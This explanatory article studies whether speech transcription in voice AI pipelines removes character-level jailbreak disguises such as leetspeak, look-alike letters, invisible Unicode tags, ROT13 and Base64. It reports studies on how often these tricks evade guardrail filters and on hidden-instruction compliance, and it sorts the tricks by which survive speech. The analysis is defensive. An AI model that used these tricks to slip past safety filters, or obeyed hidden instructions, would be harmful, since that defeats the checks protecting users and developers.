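# Speech transcription as a filter for character-level jailbreak obfuscation

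## Character-level jailbreak tricks and the path from voice to language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning the attacker is a user who types or speaks into the system's ordinary input.

Developers use safety training and safety filters to prevent harmful answers. Safety training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A safety filter, which many vendors call a guardrail, is a separate program, often a much smaller language model. It checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

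Character-level obfuscation changes letters or symbols in a message, without changing the request, so that a filter misses a word the model can still read. This works on text because the system receives exactly what someone typed. Speech has no spelling until software transcribes it, and that software mostly uses standard spelling. A voice system might therefore undo these disguises as a side effect of transcription, before the words reach any filter or model. How much protection this gives depends on the disguise and on where in the system transcription happens.

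### One word, twelve disguises

Many of the tricks below use Unicode, the standard that gives every character in every script a number. Most come from a catalogue that Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* for a test described later. The two ciphers at the bottom are older, popular tricks.

| Trick | "garden" becomes | What changes |
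|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | g4rd3n | Digits or symbols replace letters |
| Misspelling | gardn, gadren | Letters go missing or swap places |
| Look-alike characters | gаrdеn | The "a" and "e" are Cyrillic |
| Accents | gärdèn | Vowels gain marks |
| Full-width letters | ｇａｒｄｅｎ | Wide forms made for East Asian typesetting |
| Spaced letters | g a r d e n | A space follows each letter |
| Reversed or flipped text | nedrag, uǝpɹɐƃ | Order or orientation |
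| Zero-width characters | garden | Invisible characters sit between the letters |
| Unicode tags | (nothing visible) | An invisible counterpart replaces each letter |
| Emoji selectors | 🙂 | Invisible characters after the emoji carry the word |
| ROT13 | tneqra | Each letter moves thirteen places along the alphabet |
| Base64 | Z2FyZGVu | Every three bytes become four characters |

Unicode contains a block of deprecated "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary ones but are invisible on a normal screen. For example, "g" has the number 0067, and its tag counterpart has E0067. Variation selectors, used in the emoji trick, ordinarily tell a device which version of a symbol to draw, but a long enough run of them can carry a hidden message. In both cases, a human moderator looking at the screen would see nothing odd.

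NIST groups these tricks a bit differently, with Base64 under special encoding and ROT13, leetspeak and Morse code under character transformation. A third group, word transformation, covers synonyms, Pig Latin and splitting a word into pieces. A synonym is an ordinary word, so it has no odd spelling to correct.

### Why the model can read what the filter misses

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, and "g4rd3n" gets past it because the string "garden" isn't there. Learned filters can also fail because they split text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "garden" is typically one token or close to it, while "g4rd3n" is split into several. If the filter's training data rarely paired those fragments with a "harmful" label, the filter has little basis for flagging them.

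The main model gets the same fragments, but it has trained on far more text, including plenty of leetspeak and typos. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed three small open models text that had been cut into single characters and looked for the ordinary word tokens in the models' internal states. The words reappeared, with recovery scores at the best layer ranging from 51.1 to 96.8, depending on the model and the question set. The metric may overestimate recovery because it counts a word that turns up outside its own stretch of characters. The letters were all correct and in order, so the experiment bears most closely on spaced letters and zero-width characters and is weaker evidence about leetspeak or ciphers.

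The early account of why this defeats safety training, and still the standard one, comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They called the problem mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a much narrower one, so there are inputs it can understand but never learned to refuse. They tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests, using GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023, and labelled the answers by hand. The figures here are attack success rates in the strict sense, the share of requests that got a harmful answer:

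| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% |
| Base64, request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Base64, request only | 9% | 0% |

These rates are lower than the reputation of such tricks would suggest. Leetspeak had almost no effect, and Base64 became a serious attack only when the answer was encoded too. The much higher rates in the paper, up to 94% for GPT-4, came from combining Base64 with other methods, such as telling the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase.

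ROT13, by contrast, failed because the models mostly couldn't read it. Wei and colleagues marked 62% of GPT-4's ROT13 answers and 91% of Claude's as unclear. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same trouble with Base64, with 91% of its answers marked unclear. These models were protected by their inability to read the encoding, and that protection weakens as models improve. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, reported a related pattern in commercial models tested in August and September 2025. Configurations that were better at reconstructing a disguised intent could also be more likely to act on it, although he notes counterexamples. In 2026 Long, Peng and colleagues, in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, still found that safety training often fails on language formats it didn't include.

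### How well the tricks work now

Hackett and colleagues tested twelve character tricks against six filters: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, a detector from Vijil and two versions of one from ProtectAI. They applied the tricks to 78 jailbreak prompts and 476 prompt injections, which are instructions crafted to pull a model away from its assigned task. They then measured how often a filter passed a disguised prompt as harmless. The paper calls this an attack success rate, but "evasion rate" is a safer name because a prompt that passes the filter counts as a success even if no model gives a harmful answer.

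Text hidden in emoji selectors got past every filter every time. Leetspeak evaded detection for 95% of the jailbreaks and 81% of the injections, reversed text for 99% and 79%, and Unicode tags for 82% and 90%. Accents, look-alikes, zero-width characters and full-width letters had evasion rates between 44% and 76%. Randomly deleting letters was the least effective trick, evading detection for 8% of the jailbreaks and 27% of the injections.

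Some of these evasion rates partly reflect prompts the filters would have missed without any disguise. The five filters tested on plain jailbreaks missed about 5% of them on average. Deleting letters raised that rate by roughly three percentage points, while leetspeak raised it by about ninety. ProtectAI's first version caught only 38% of plain injections, so much of its 77% evasion rate is not due to disguise. Vijil's detector shows the effect of disguise more clearly, because it caught 99% of plain injections but missed 88% of disguised ones. ProtectAI's second version did far better, with an average evasion rate of 20%. Only the emoji and tag tricks evaded it at high rates, so even a small filter can cope with the visible tricks.

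Leetspeak had little effect on GPT-4 or Claude in 2023 but got past most filters in 2025. The comparison is loose because the years, prompts and measures all differ, but it suggests that number-for-letter swaps work mainly against filters, and that restoring the letters before the text reaches the filter would help the filter more than the model.

Smaller open models may respond differently. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports more than 2,800 attempts on seven of them. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 18.5% for a 20-billion-parameter model to 85.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Size didn't predict the result, and within one model family the 8-billion version resisted the attacks much better than the 14-billion one. Across the models, Base64 worked in 64% of attempts and zero-width characters in 54%. The study used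 ten base prompts and relied on keyword rules for much of the scoring, so the gaps between models are more believable than the exact figures.

For invisible text the most careful test is by Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. He took 30 harmless trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a different, wrong answer. One version used Unicode tags. The other spelled the instruction in binary with two kinds of zero-width character, eight per letter, so "garden" would take 48 invisible characters. He varied how much the prompt revealed about the code, from nothing to full decoding rules, and whether the model could run Python. Five models produced 8,308 graded outputs, and these are the shares that followed the hidden instruction:

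| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With Python, a model can decode the hidden text using a few lines of string handling instead of having to recognize the pattern itself. But hints mattered more than the averages suggest. With no hint and no code execution, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with code execution but no hint the range was 0 to 11%. The rates near 100% all came from conditions where the prompt mentioned the hidden text. Results also split oddly between companies. GPT-5.2 followed the zero-width version about 70% of the time when it had hints and Python, and almost never followed the tags, while Claude Opus 4 did best on tags. Graves guesses that this is due to differences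 in how the companies tokenize text, but he didn't test it. Because the hidden instructions were harmless, the experiment tested whether a model can receive a message this way, but not whether it would then answer a harmful one.

### From a voice to a transcript

Everything so far assumes that the attacker's characters reach the filter and the model intact. In a voice system, the prompt goes through more steps before reaching them. A person speaks it, or text-to-speech (TTS) software reads it aloud, and a speech recognizer transcribes the recording. A text model then answers the transcript, and separate TTS software usually speaks the answer.

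In this arrangement, called a cascaded system, the text model receives only the transcript. *ChipChat* (2025) describes it as the traditional design for spoken dialogue, a chain of specialized parts. *FireRedChat* (2025), for example, combines a recognizer called FireRedASR, the text model Qwen2.5 and a separate speech generator. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls the design a chained pipeline and recommends it to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the text model responds.

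An end-to-end speech model processes audio directly, without a separate transcript. This could let it use tone, emphasis and emotion, which a transcript leaves out, but it also removes the natural place for a text filter to catch disguised words.

Some products fall between cascaded and end-to-end designs. *FireRedChat* also comes in a "semi-cascaded" version, where one audio model replaces the recognizer and the text model while the speech generator stays separate, so the input side is end-to-end. OpenAI offers a single voice model through its Realtime API, as well as GPT-Live, where a live model handles the conversation and sends reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. If that backend works from text, the live model is in effect doing some of a recognizer's job, and the spelling it passes on matters as much as a recognizer's would.

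The two designs may also behave more alike than their diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades built from the speech recognizer Whisper and, for the open models, the same underlying language model. The end-to-end model Ultravox agreed almost perfectly with its matching cascade on sorting news stories by topic (0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both got a story wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Words of the transcript appeared in the model's internal states, and erasure experiments indicate that the model needed that text to do the task. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on comparable tasks.

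So an end-to-end model might remove a disguise much as a cascade does, by forming something like a transcript internally. But those comparisons used ordinary sentences in synthetic voices, with no spelled-out words or spoken code. Agreement on news topics is weak evidence of how a model handles a string of letters.

A string like "g4rd3n" must be spoken before it can enter the cascade. A person who reads it as "garden" drops the digits before any software is involved. TTS software might do the same, or it might read out the 4 and the 3. The recognizer then transcribes the audio, and its training favors standard spellings. The transcript goes to the filter and the text model, and Schwarz warns that later stages tend to accept the output of earlier ones without checking it again.

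Even without the disguise, the filter or the model's own training still has to refuse the request. If the transcript reads "garden", the attacker has asked for a garden in plain English. The benefit is that the filter and the model now receive the spelling they handle best. For each row of the table, it matters whether speaking or transcription removes the disguise, and whether an attacker can find something to say that stays disguised through both steps.

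## How a speech recognizer decides on a spelling

A recording of someone saying "garden" contains no letters, so a speech recognizer has to choose a spelling for it. OpenAI's recognizer Whisper is a convenient example because OpenAI has published its design and code. Whisper dates from 2022, but *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2025) still describes it as state of the art for many recordings made in difficult conditions.

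### From sound to tokens

Whisper, the speech recognizer described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), first cuts the audio into 30-second segments. It turns each segment into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The grid has 80 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so if "garden" takes half a second to say, it fills about 50 columns.

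A neural network called the encoder then processes the grid. Its first layers halve the number of columns, and later layers combine information from across the whole segment. The encoder outputs a long list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio, or about 25 lists for "garden". These lists describe the sound in a form the next network can use.

That next network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability:

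p(next token | earlier tokens, audio)

The bar means "given". Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole transcript. The simplest method is greedy decoding, where the software repeatedly adds the most likely token to the transcript until it reaches a token that marks the end. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts (five in their case) and compares their overall scores.

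The earlier tokens include control tokens, which specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate. They can also include the transcript of the previous segment. Radford and colleagues supplied that transcript for some training examples, hoping the decoder would learn to use context when the audio was ambiguous. They call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It predicts the next piece of text, as a chatbot's model does, but it also uses the recording.

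### Why "garden" beats "gardin"

Suppose someone says "garden" clearly. "Gardin" would sound the same, so the audio fits both spellings equally well. But "garden" is far commoner in writing. Say it is 100,000 times likelier than "gardin" to turn up at this point in a transcript (the figure is an illustration, not a measurement). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two ratios:

p(garden | audio) / p(gardin | audio)

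= [p(audio | garden) / p(audio | gardin)] × [p(garden) / p(gardin)]

= 1 × 100,000

The last ratio is the prior odds, or how much likelier one spelling is than the other before accounting for the audio. Here "gardin" has about a 1 in 100,000 chance, so greedy decoding will never pick it.

Mispronouncing the word may not be enough to change the spelling. If the speaker says "gar-deen" and the audio fits "gardin" 50 times better than "garden", "garden" is still ahead by 2,000 to 1. For some of the disguises in the earlier table, pronunciation can't help. A zero-width character makes no sound, and a Cyrillic "a" in the middle of an English word sounds the same as a Latin one. The audio ratio stays at 1 however the speaker says the word, so the prior alone determines the spelling.

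Noise also gives the prior more influence, because a noisy recording fits many words about equally well. Kocharov and colleagues note that both machine learning models and human listeners rely more on prior expectations when the sound is unclear. They warn that a recognizer may then replace a rare word with a more common one.

The prior depends on context, though. After several sentences about a firm named Gardin, the recognizer could favor that spelling instead. Homophones such as "flour" and "flower" are both ordinary words, so only context can distinguish them.

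Whisper sometimes picks a token at random. If a transcript has a low average probability or repeats itself too much, the software tries again with a higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. The temperature rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so in this example "gardin" would still turn up only about once in 100,000 tries.

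Splitting Whisper's choice into sound and prior is an interpretation, because the model has no separate part for each. Many older recognizers had an acoustic model that scored the sound and a separate language model that scored the text. Whisper produces a single probability, so there is no separate prior for "gardin" to look up. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder's language modeling explains part of Whisper's robustness, but they say it's unclear how much comes from the decoder and how much from the encoder.

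### A habit from the training text

Whisper learned to spell from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. These transcripts probably contain far less leetspeak than a chatbot's training text, since a transcriber who hears "garden" has little reason to type "g4rd3n".

Radford and colleagues also removed transcripts that other recognizers had produced, looking for signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They ranked their data sources by error rate and size, inspected them by hand and dropped the bad ones. Otherwise they left the text mostly unchanged, with its punctuation, capitals and numerals.

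Early versions of Whisper inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of its training transcripts labeled each speaker. A short round of extra training on transcripts without these labels stopped this. Whisper also learned standard spelling from its training transcripts, so training it on different text could presumably weaken that tendency too.

The filter may already be weaker outside English. Most languages in Whisper's training data had less than 1,000 hours of audio, and Whisper makes many more mistakes in them. It may therefore be less likely to choose the standard spelling of the word for "garden" in one of those languages than in English.

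Even in English, nothing forces Whisper to use standard spelling. Its vocabulary works at the level of bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can output any string in UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode, including Cyrillic look-alikes, emoji, zero-width characters and invisible tags. Whisper has a very strong tendency to leave such characters out, but a recognizer whose vocabulary consists of 26 letters, an apostrophe and a space is guaranteed to.

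The Whisper paper's appendix lists twelve steps for standardizing English text, which are used for scoring the model's transcripts and don't affect how it spells words. They strip accents and symbols, delete anything in brackets, expand contractions, change British spellings to American ones and turn "ten thousand dollars" into "$10000". Word error rate counts substituted, missing and added words against a reference transcript, so without these steps it would penalize harmless differences in formatting. On some datasets, standardization cut the measured error rate by up to half.

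The transcript that a user or a text model receives hasn't gone through any of this. A published word error rate is therefore poor evidence about odd characters in Whisper's raw output, since the scoring software may have deleted them before counting errors.

### Learners, parents and dialect speakers

Some of the best evidence that recognizers regularize speech comes from researchers trying to prevent it. In *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a chatbot that corrects children's spoken English, which it can't do if the recognizer has already fixed the mistakes. They recorded 85 hours of English from 327 pupils in Swiss schools, and human transcribers wrote down what the children said and marked the errors.

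When one child said "It have a Lampe", using the German word, Whisper-Large wrote "it has a lamp". It also changed "What do you favourite food?" to "what's your favorite food". The table shows the share of cases in which each recognizer made some common corrections. XLSR-1B has a different design, and the last column shows results for a smaller model that Michot and colleagues tuned on their own recordings to preserve speakers' errors.

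| Child said | Recognizer wrote | Whisper-Large | XLSR-1B | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de | the | 87% | 81% | 95% |
| dis | this | 83% | 72% | 85% |
| a | an | 40% | 26% | 3% |
| you | your | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| have | has | 23% | 5% | 2% |
| Average of the 20 commonest miscorrections | | 26.5% | 22.9% | 15.6% |

The average overstates how much the recognizers correct in general, because it covers the errors they most often got wrong. Whisper-Large preserved 67% on another list, of the 20 errors the recognizers most often kept.

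The top two rows matter most for disguised words. "Have" and "has" are both real words with different sounds, so the audio can outweigh the prior. "De" is a mispronunciation of "the", and the prior gives it almost no support as an English word. All three recognizers wrote the standard form most of the time, including the one tuned to keep errors. A misspelling such as "gardin" is more like "de" than like "have", so Whisper would probably correct it more often than its 26.5% average suggests.

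Kocharov and colleagues found similar tidying in adult speech. They used recordings from microphones that young children wore all day, which picked up parents talking in noisy homes. They built software to predict which of Whisper's transcripts were reliable, then examined 200 utterances where it had rated the transcript reliable but the human transcriber's version differed.

In 66 of these the differences were minor. Whisper wrote "going to" for "gonna", "kind of" for "kinda" and "20" for "twenty". In another 84 it added, dropped or changed words, typically making the sentence more grammatical or complete than what the parent had said. Only 50 were plain mishearings. Tidying is therefore a common reason for errors in transcripts that look reliable, though the sample contained only disagreements and so doesn't show how often Whisper tidies speech overall.

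Dialects are a harder test because they can differ from the standard language in vocabulary and grammar as well as sound. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) used four hours of children's stories read by professional speakers in dialects from across Bavaria. An annotator transcribed each sentence twice, once in an improvised dialect spelling and once in Standard German. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German version.

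The team also checked Whisper large-v3's output word by word on a sample of about 4,200 words. Where a dialect word differed from the standard one only in its sound or ending, Whisper wrote the exact standard form 75% of the time. Where the dialect used a different word altogether, it wrote the exact standard form only 8% of the time and made errors 63% of the time. It never changed dialect word order to match the standard reference, although most of what it wrote was still acceptable German. Some of these categories contained only a few dozen words, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large.

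That suggests transcription would also undo only some jailbreak disguises. A recognizer can restore a word's usual spelling, but it has no particular tendency to replace an unusual word with the plain one the speaker means.

The errors in that study can also look like correct text. In one sentence the dialect verb "ausschwärma", to spread out, became "Ausschwärmer", roughly "swarmers". A strong prior can turn an unfamiliar sound into the wrong real word, leaving no odd spelling for a later filter to flag.

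### Recognizers that keep more of the sound

XLSR-1B and several other recognizers in these studies use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) instead of a decoder like Whisper's. The model labels each short slice of audio with a letter or a blank, and the software merges the repeats. The system doesn't predict the next word from the ones before it unless someone adds a separate language model.

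On the Bavarian stories, the CTC models' transcripts stayed closer to the dialect than Whisper's did. The larger XLS-R model had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect transcripts and 33% against the Standard German ones. Staying close to the dialect is a drawback for a filter that relies on standard spelling.

*Kidspeak* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the two designs handle difficult speech. A four-year-old who wasn't a native English speaker described someone "looking at the frog" who then "cracked his egg". Whisper produced "recognize the fog" and "grab this egg", while the CTC model Wav2Vec 2.0 produced fragments such as "practis ed". This is a single example chosen to make a point, but it's typical of the designs. Whisper's mistakes tend to be real words in plausible phrases, while a CTC model's are more often strings that no dictionary contains.

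A recognizer can still standardize spelling without the decoder. With no language model attached, XLSR-1B wrote "the" for "de" 81% of the time in the Swiss recordings. It was trained on recordings of people reading English text aloud, and the transcripts of such recordings use standard spelling whatever the reader's accent.

Training on faithful transcripts weakens the habit, but unevenly. Michot and colleagues' tuned model nearly stopped changing "a" to "an" and "have" to "has", yet it wrote "the" for "de" even more often than Whisper did. The team also converted all its training text to lowercase and spelled out the numbers, so the text contained no digits from which the model could learn to write strings like "g4rd3n".

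Sharma and colleagues gave Whisper's encoder two decoders, trained together on the same audio. One writes ordinary English, and the other writes phonetic symbols for therapists who need to know exactly how a child pronounced something. A phonetic decoder also removes spelling differences, because "garden" and "gardin" get the same symbols if they sound the same. But a text filter would have as much trouble with those symbols as with a cipher unless something first converted them to English spelling.

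Kocharov and colleagues see no easy way to make a recognizer transcribe exact pronunciations while staying robust to noise. The same expectations that help it recognize speech in a noisy kitchen also make it write "gonna" as "going to". Commercial voice products need that robustness, so they will probably keep standardizing speech in this way.

An end-to-end speech model doesn't have to choose a spelling. The sWuggy test is one way to see what such a model retains. It pairs a real word with an invented one that follows the same sound patterns. The model passes an item if it gives the real word a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

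*GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.7% for its largest model, which was trained on six million hours of speech and no text. Moshi, an earlier end-to-end model, scored between 72.6% and 74.8%, depending on its training. So these models can often distinguish invented words from real ones. In a cascaded system, the recognizer might transcribe an invented word as a real one, and the text model then couldn't detect the difference.

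The text models that Higuchi and colleagues used for comparison scored higher than the speech models with the same amount of training data, up to 83.8% against 79.3%, but the text models received the invented spellings in writing. In a cascade, the recognizer would first have to produce those spellings from speech.

### Numbers, word lists and prompts

Some parts of a voice system are designed to change spelling. Inverse text normalization turns spoken forms into written ones, such as "twenty five" into "25". Many recognizers do this in a separate step, often with simple rules. Whisper has no such step because its training transcripts already contained numerals and currency signs, so the decoder learned to write them directly. An operator can switch off a separate step or compare the text before and after it, but Whisper produces no earlier version to compare.

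Either way, a transcript can contain digits and symbols even though the speaker only said words. The same words can also have more than one correct written form. In *Mind the Gap*, Altinok (2025) gives the example of "two one two five three two one", which should be written as "212-5321" if it is a phone number and "2125321" if it is a student ID. The recognizer has to infer from context which kind of number it is.

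Altinok's remedy is to train Whisper on transcripts that label dates, sums of money and similar items, and to add five seconds of audio for context on each side of the usual 30 seconds. A filter needs to match a blocked number in all its common formats. Digits can also get into a transcript when someone reads out a string of letters and numbers, because the recognizer then has no ordinary word to use instead.

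Custom vocabulary lists change the prior more directly. Companies use them to help a recognizer transcribe product names, contacts or medical terms correctly. Whisper has no dedicated place for such a list, so operators put the words in its prompt, where the transcript of the previous segment would normally go. The decoder then chooses each token using p(next token | earlier tokens, audio, prompt).

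Jogi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*, measured the effect on eleven English datasets. For each utterance they made a list of 70 words, which included the rare words the speaker actually used along with decoys. These are the average word error rates:

| Setup | Words on the list | Other words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, no list | 23.7% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
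| Whisper with list | 18.0% | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuned Whisper with list | 11.2% | 8.7% | 8.9% |

The list helped Whisper transcribe the rare words but caused enough errors elsewhere to make the transcripts worse overall. Jogi and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's training, in which the prompt was always earlier speech, never a list. They fine-tuned Whisper on 670 hours of recordings with lists attached, which removed most of the side effects. The gains would probably be somewhat smaller in real use, since an operator can't know in advance which rare words a caller will use.

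A list like this can also undo the protection that standard spelling gives. If the firm Gardin adds its name to the list, the 100,000-to-1 odds against that spelling could shrink or reverse, and a customer who says "garden" may get "Gardin" in the transcript. A filter that searches for "garden" would then miss it. This is a minor problem with one brand name, because an operator can add the name to the filter. The problem would be more serious if the list automatically included text that users can edit, such as contact names or file titles, because users could then choose the odd spelling. Jogi and colleagues tested genuine rare words, not deliberate misspellings, so we can only guess how far a list could push Whisper toward "g4rd3n".

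Using the prompt in the ordinary way, to carry over earlier text, causes a milder version of the same problem. Radford and colleagues found that a bad transcript of one segment can spoil the next. Supplying the previous text reduced their average error on long recordings only slightly, from 10.2% to 10.0%, and raised it from 4.6% to 6.2% on clips from a late-night television show. Once an odd spelling enters the transcript, it becomes context for the next segment, which makes that spelling somewhat more likely to appear again.

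## Which written tricks can be spoken at all

A written disguise can only get into a voice system if someone, or some software, can say it aloud. Two questions sort the tricks by how far they get:

1. Do the altered characters change what a reader says? The Cyrillic letters in "gаrdеn" don't, so that disguise disappears before there is any audio.
2. If they do, what would a listener write down? It could be the ordinary word, a different word, or a string of letters and digits.

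Someone who reads "gardin" aloud with a clear "i" sounds slightly off, but a listener would still write "garden". A listener would probably write "nedrag" as something like "Ned rag". Almost nobody can pronounce "tneqra", so a reader has to spell it aloud, and the listener writes down the letters.

Some disguises, such as "g4rd3n", can be read aloud in more than one way, and an attacker can choose whichever reading keeps the disguise. Anyone judging a system's security should therefore classify each trick by the reading that best preserves the disguise.

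Digits are especially ambiguous because they can stand for either a letter's shape or a sound. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of the gaming platform's chat filter, gives the examples "CHAT5" and "d8ing". The 5 is there because it looks like an S, so saying "five" spoils the word, but the 8 is there for its sound, so reading it aloud gives "dating".

The table applies both questions to "garden". A "no" in the last column means none of the cited studies tested that row, so the row is a prediction based on how readers and software work.

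| Trick | A person says | TTS may | Expected transcript | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | "Garden" | Ignore them, or stumble where they split the word | garden | No |
| Unicode tags | Nothing | Stay silent | Nothing | No |
| Emoji selectors | "Smiley face", or nothing | Name the emoji or skip it | smiley face, or nothing | No |
| Look-alikes (gаrdеn) | "Garden" | Drop the Cyrillic letters | garden from a person, often a wrong word from TTS | TTS only |
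| Accents (gärdèn) | "Garden" | Ignore the marks, change the vowels or drop the letters | garden, less reliably from TTS | People's reading only |
| Full-width letters | "Garden" | Read them normally or drop them | garden from a person | No |
| Sound-alike misspelling (gardin) | "Garden" or "gar-din" | Say either, or correct the spelling first | garden | Similar words only |
| Missing or swapped letters (gardn, gadren) | "Garden" or "gad-ren" | Say what is there, or correct it first | garden, or a wrong word | No |
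| Leetspeak (g4rd3n) | "Garden", or letters and numbers | Drop the digits or read them out | garden, or letters and digits | TTS only |
| Spaced letters (g a r d e n) | Six letter names | Name the letters, perhaps reading "a" as the article | Letters, or garden | No |
| Reversed text (nedrag) | "Ned-rag" | Say the same | A wrong word or two | No |
| Upside-down text (uǝpɹɐƃ) | "Garden", with some effort | Drop or misread the odd letters | garden from a person | No |
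| ROT13 (tneqra) | Six letter names | Name the letters or garble them | Letters, or a wrong word | No |
| Base64 (Z2FyZGVu) | Seven letter names and "two" | Name the characters or garble them | Letters and a digit | No |

A request written in Unicode tag characters or emoji variation selectors is invisible, so it never gets into the audio. A word split by zero-width characters is still visible, so a person reads it aloud as usual and the filter receives it in plain spelling.

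Spaced letters, ciphers and leetspeak read character by character can stay obfuscated when spoken, because every letter and digit has a name. Base64 is more fragile than ROT13 because it is case-sensitive. If a speaker names the characters of "Z2FyZGVu" without saying which are capitals, the transcript might be "Z2FYZGVU", which decodes to "gaXdeT" instead of "garden". A capable model could perhaps still guess the word. ROT13 works in either case, so "TNEQRA" decodes just as well as "tneqra".

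### Many spellings, one sound

The tricks that speech removes most reliably all fail for the same reason. Let R(w) be the sound a reader makes for the written string w, and let T(s) be the transcript a recognizer produces from the sound s. For two strings w₁ and w₂:

if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then T(R(w₁)) = T(R(w₂))

If the plain and disguised words sound the same, a speech recognizer can't tell them apart. Transcripts may still differ because recordings vary and Whisper sometimes picks tokens at random, but these differences don't depend on which string was written. Even a poor recognizer would make the same errors equally often for both versions. A disguise that exists only in the code points, the numbers Unicode assigns to characters, is therefore lost when both strings are read aloud the same way.

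When a person reads text aloud, different spellings merge twice, first when the screen displays the code points and again when the reader turns the visible text into sound. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) formally describes the first step. Many different Unicode sequences produce the same visible text, so nobody can recover the original sequence from what appears on the screen.

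Even a short word can be written as thousands of different character sequences that look the same. In "garden", the "a" and the "e" each have a Cyrillic twin, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 versions. If each of the five gaps between letters is empty or holds one of three common zero-width characters, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements, for a total of 4,096 strings that look like "garden". A person reads them all aloud the same way, so a filter that works on a transcript of the speech has to handle only one string, rather than the 4,096 that a filter working on the original code points has to handle.

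The argument assumes that the reader can make out the word. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* by replacing some letters in common English words with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts. Crowdworkers saw two disguised versions of a word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or marked both or neither as legible. About two thirds of the disguised words in the test set counted as legible, but the team had searched for borderline cases, so this share doesn't measure how legible such disguises are in general. Neither the number of replaced letters nor how much the replacements differed from the originals predicted legibility well.

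In a real attack the speaker usually knows the intended word, so legibility matters less unless another person or software reads the attacker's text aloud.

The argument also doesn't apply to jailbreaks that contain no odd characters. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used TTS to convert attacks designed for text models into speech, and most still worked on cascaded systems. Many well-known text attacks rely on role play or nested stories written in standard spelling, so reading them aloud removes nothing.

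### What text-to-speech does with odd characters

TTS software usually works from the code points rather than an image of the text. It therefore lacks the first of the two mergers, and a change to the text that no person would notice can alter the speech it produces.

Many text-to-speech (TTS) systems start with text normalization, which rewrites the input as speakable words. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) explains that developers have to write rules by hand for cases such as "$20", which should become "twenty dollars". Those rules cover ordinary writing, so a digit in the middle of a word may trigger a rule meant for something else. The leetspeak alphabet in *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on detecting disguised prompts, turns "garden" into "64rd3n", which a TTS system might start reading as "sixty-four".

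A normalization step could also undo the disguise. The system in *Arabic Text-To-Speech (TTS) Data Preparation* (2022) has a built-in spell checker, which could correct a misspelling before the system generates any audio. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) uses a language model for normalization, with a prompt to write out numbers, turn special characters into words and express unspeakable symbols in clear spoken language without losing their meaning. A model with those instructions might well turn "g4rd3n" into "garden", but the prompt covers formatting and doesn't mention disguised words.

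Without help, TTS has trouble even with harmless symbols. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a paper on spoken questions about code, describes gaps in the audio where operators such as "==" and "!=" should have been. TTS could also pronounce "API" as a single word or run the parts of a variable name together. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for TTS systems, has a category for difficult pronunciation that includes web addresses and passwords, probably the closest thing in ordinary text to a string like "Z2FyZGVu".

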